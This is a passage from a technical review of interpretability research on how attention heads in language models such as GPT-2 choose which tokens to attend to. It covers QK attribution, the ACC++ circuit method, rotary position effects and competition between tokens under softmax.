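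$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_t^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

The vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the directions on the query and key sides, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of their interaction. The researchers add an extra entry to the residual vectors to account for the biases in GPT-2's queries and keys.

When a head attended strongly to a token, a few terms usually accounted for its score. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less and kept the rest, often just two or three. This rule can discard terms that are not small. If the terms are 5, 2, 1, −1 and −2, it keeps only the 5, because the other four sum to zero. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that their way of separating signal from noise is imperfect.

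The number of terms varied with the type of head. Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one pair of directions, while S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as one might expect if it has to compare whole tokens. These results agree with the labels from the attention-output latents and add a reason why the heads differ.

Franco and Crovella then checked which earlier heads wrote along the selected directions. They traced the IOI circuit on 256 prompts, starting from the three name-mover heads. The clearest input to head 9.9 at the last token came from head 8.6, and Kissane and colleagues had studied the same path. Removing a traced signal usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it usually helped. These interventions changed the residual vector only slightly, with a cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors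 that was typically above 0.999.

### A second look at the two name orders

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduced ACC++, a successor to this method. Its main improvement is to measure effects on the attention weight instead of the score. For every earlier component and every pair of singular directions, ACC++ estimates how much the component's output along a direction in that pair increases the weight on the chosen token. It then removes the most important contributions, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the connections in the circuit.

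This made the circuits much smaller than those from a 2025 version of the method. The researchers also used a language model to describe each connection and then tested whether a judge model accepted the description more often on strongly activating texts than on random ones. The results for the IOI task were as follows:

| Model | Connections, 2025 version | Connections, ACC++ | Connections that passed the test |
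|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A description only has to beat chance to pass the test, so even the 63% figure does not measure how many connections are well understood. The share was also lowest in the largest of the three models.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first, and one for BABA prompts. The signals reaching head 9.9 at the last token differed sharply between the groups. On BABA prompts, four heads mark the correct name with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token, which causes head 9.9 to attend to the name.

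This supports Kissane and colleagues' conclusion that head 8.6 helps raise attention to the correct name on BABA prompts. ACC++ shows this without an SAE and also identifies heads that supply the information on the key side. The agreement on ABBA prompts is less specific, because the descriptions there refer only to general cues about parallel structure.

The second item in the pair is always the name after "and", so the result does not show whether the model relies on that word or on the order of the names. The finding also may not apply to other models, since the circuits in Pythia-160M grouped by the wording of the sentence rather than the order of the names.

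### Position

Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The score then depends on the distance $\Delta$ between the tokens through a rotation matrix $R_\Delta$:

$$q_t^\top R_\Delta\, k_s = q_t^\top k_s + q_t^\top (R_\Delta - I)\, k_s$$

The first term on the right is the same at any distance, and the second is the effect of position. A sum over pairs of residual-stream latents that uses only $W_{QK}$ misses the second term. Kamath and colleagues note this problem and expect their method can be adapted. ACC++ handles it by applying the rotations to the token vectors first, so one matrix per head is enough.

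Position affects attention more in some heads than in others. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measured the size of the positional part of the query-key matrix relative to the fixed part, averaged over a range of distances. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores tended to have smaller positional parts, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This fits the idea that induction heads match content wherever it occurs. However, the measure describes what a head's weights allow rather than what the head does on a given text. The induction scores also came from repeated random tokens, so the correlations provide little evidence about looser forms of induction.

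For other heads, position can determine where they attend. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates each key as the sum of a positional part and a content part. The softmax exponentiates attention scores, so the two parts contribute factors that multiply. If a nearby token has a positional factor of 4 and a content factor of 1, and a distant token has factors of 1 and 8, their products are 4 and 8. The distant token then gets two thirds of the attention the two receive, even though the positional factor favors the nearby one.

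Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues included the rotation from the start in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple parts. Each part of a query or key matrix reads one direction of the residual stream and can affect several heads at once. They trained the parts so that only a few are necessary on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage.

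In the second attention layer, one query part and one key part are active on nearly every token. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the heads that had attended there. Previous-token behaviour in this model therefore depends on a computation shared by several heads, including one that an ordinary search would identify as the previous-token head. The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation and other boundaries, and this interaction is stronger at longer distances. QK diagonalisation could not represent the query part with a single unit, because it pairs each unit with only one other.

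The result supports the idea from the attention-output SAEs that one behaviour can be spread across several heads. It does not fully meet the standard Luger and colleagues set in May 2026 for a confirmed example of attention superposition. They wanted a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head, and the previous-token pattern is easy to see in the main head alone. The heads also seem to differ in most of the information they read from the recent tokens, so they are not simply copies of one another.

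### Competition between tokens

A large term in a QK attribution can have no effect on where a head attends, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, ignoring position, the interaction between a latent at the attending token and the constant key-side bias is the same for every source token, so it cancels out in the softmax. A pair of latents matters only to the extent that its contribution differs between source tokens.

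*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits queries and keys into an average part and a token-specific part. The interaction between the average query and the token-specific part of the keys shows which tokens a head favours regardless of the attending token. The general tendency to attend to correct answers is this kind of effect. The interaction between the token-specific parts of the query and key shows which combinations of tokens produce unusually strong attention. In the examples studied, only a small share of latent pairs interacted strongly.

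Competition between tokens can also perform a computation. If a head always scores tokens of type A higher than tokens of type B, it attends to A when A is present and to B otherwise. Looking at one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal this rule. Luger and colleagues studied pairs one at a time and say they do not know how often heads use such priorities. Kamath and colleagues can compute positive and negative contributions for every source token, but they have to look for important competitors by hand. ACC++ accounts for competition when it selects signals, but it explains one attention weight on one prompt and doesn't produce a general rule.

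Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention sparser. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between latents took on average 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the resulting model than in the original GPT-2. This leaves less attention to explain, but explaining why a head attends from one token to another still requires a method such as QK attribution, and the explanation applies to the retrained model.
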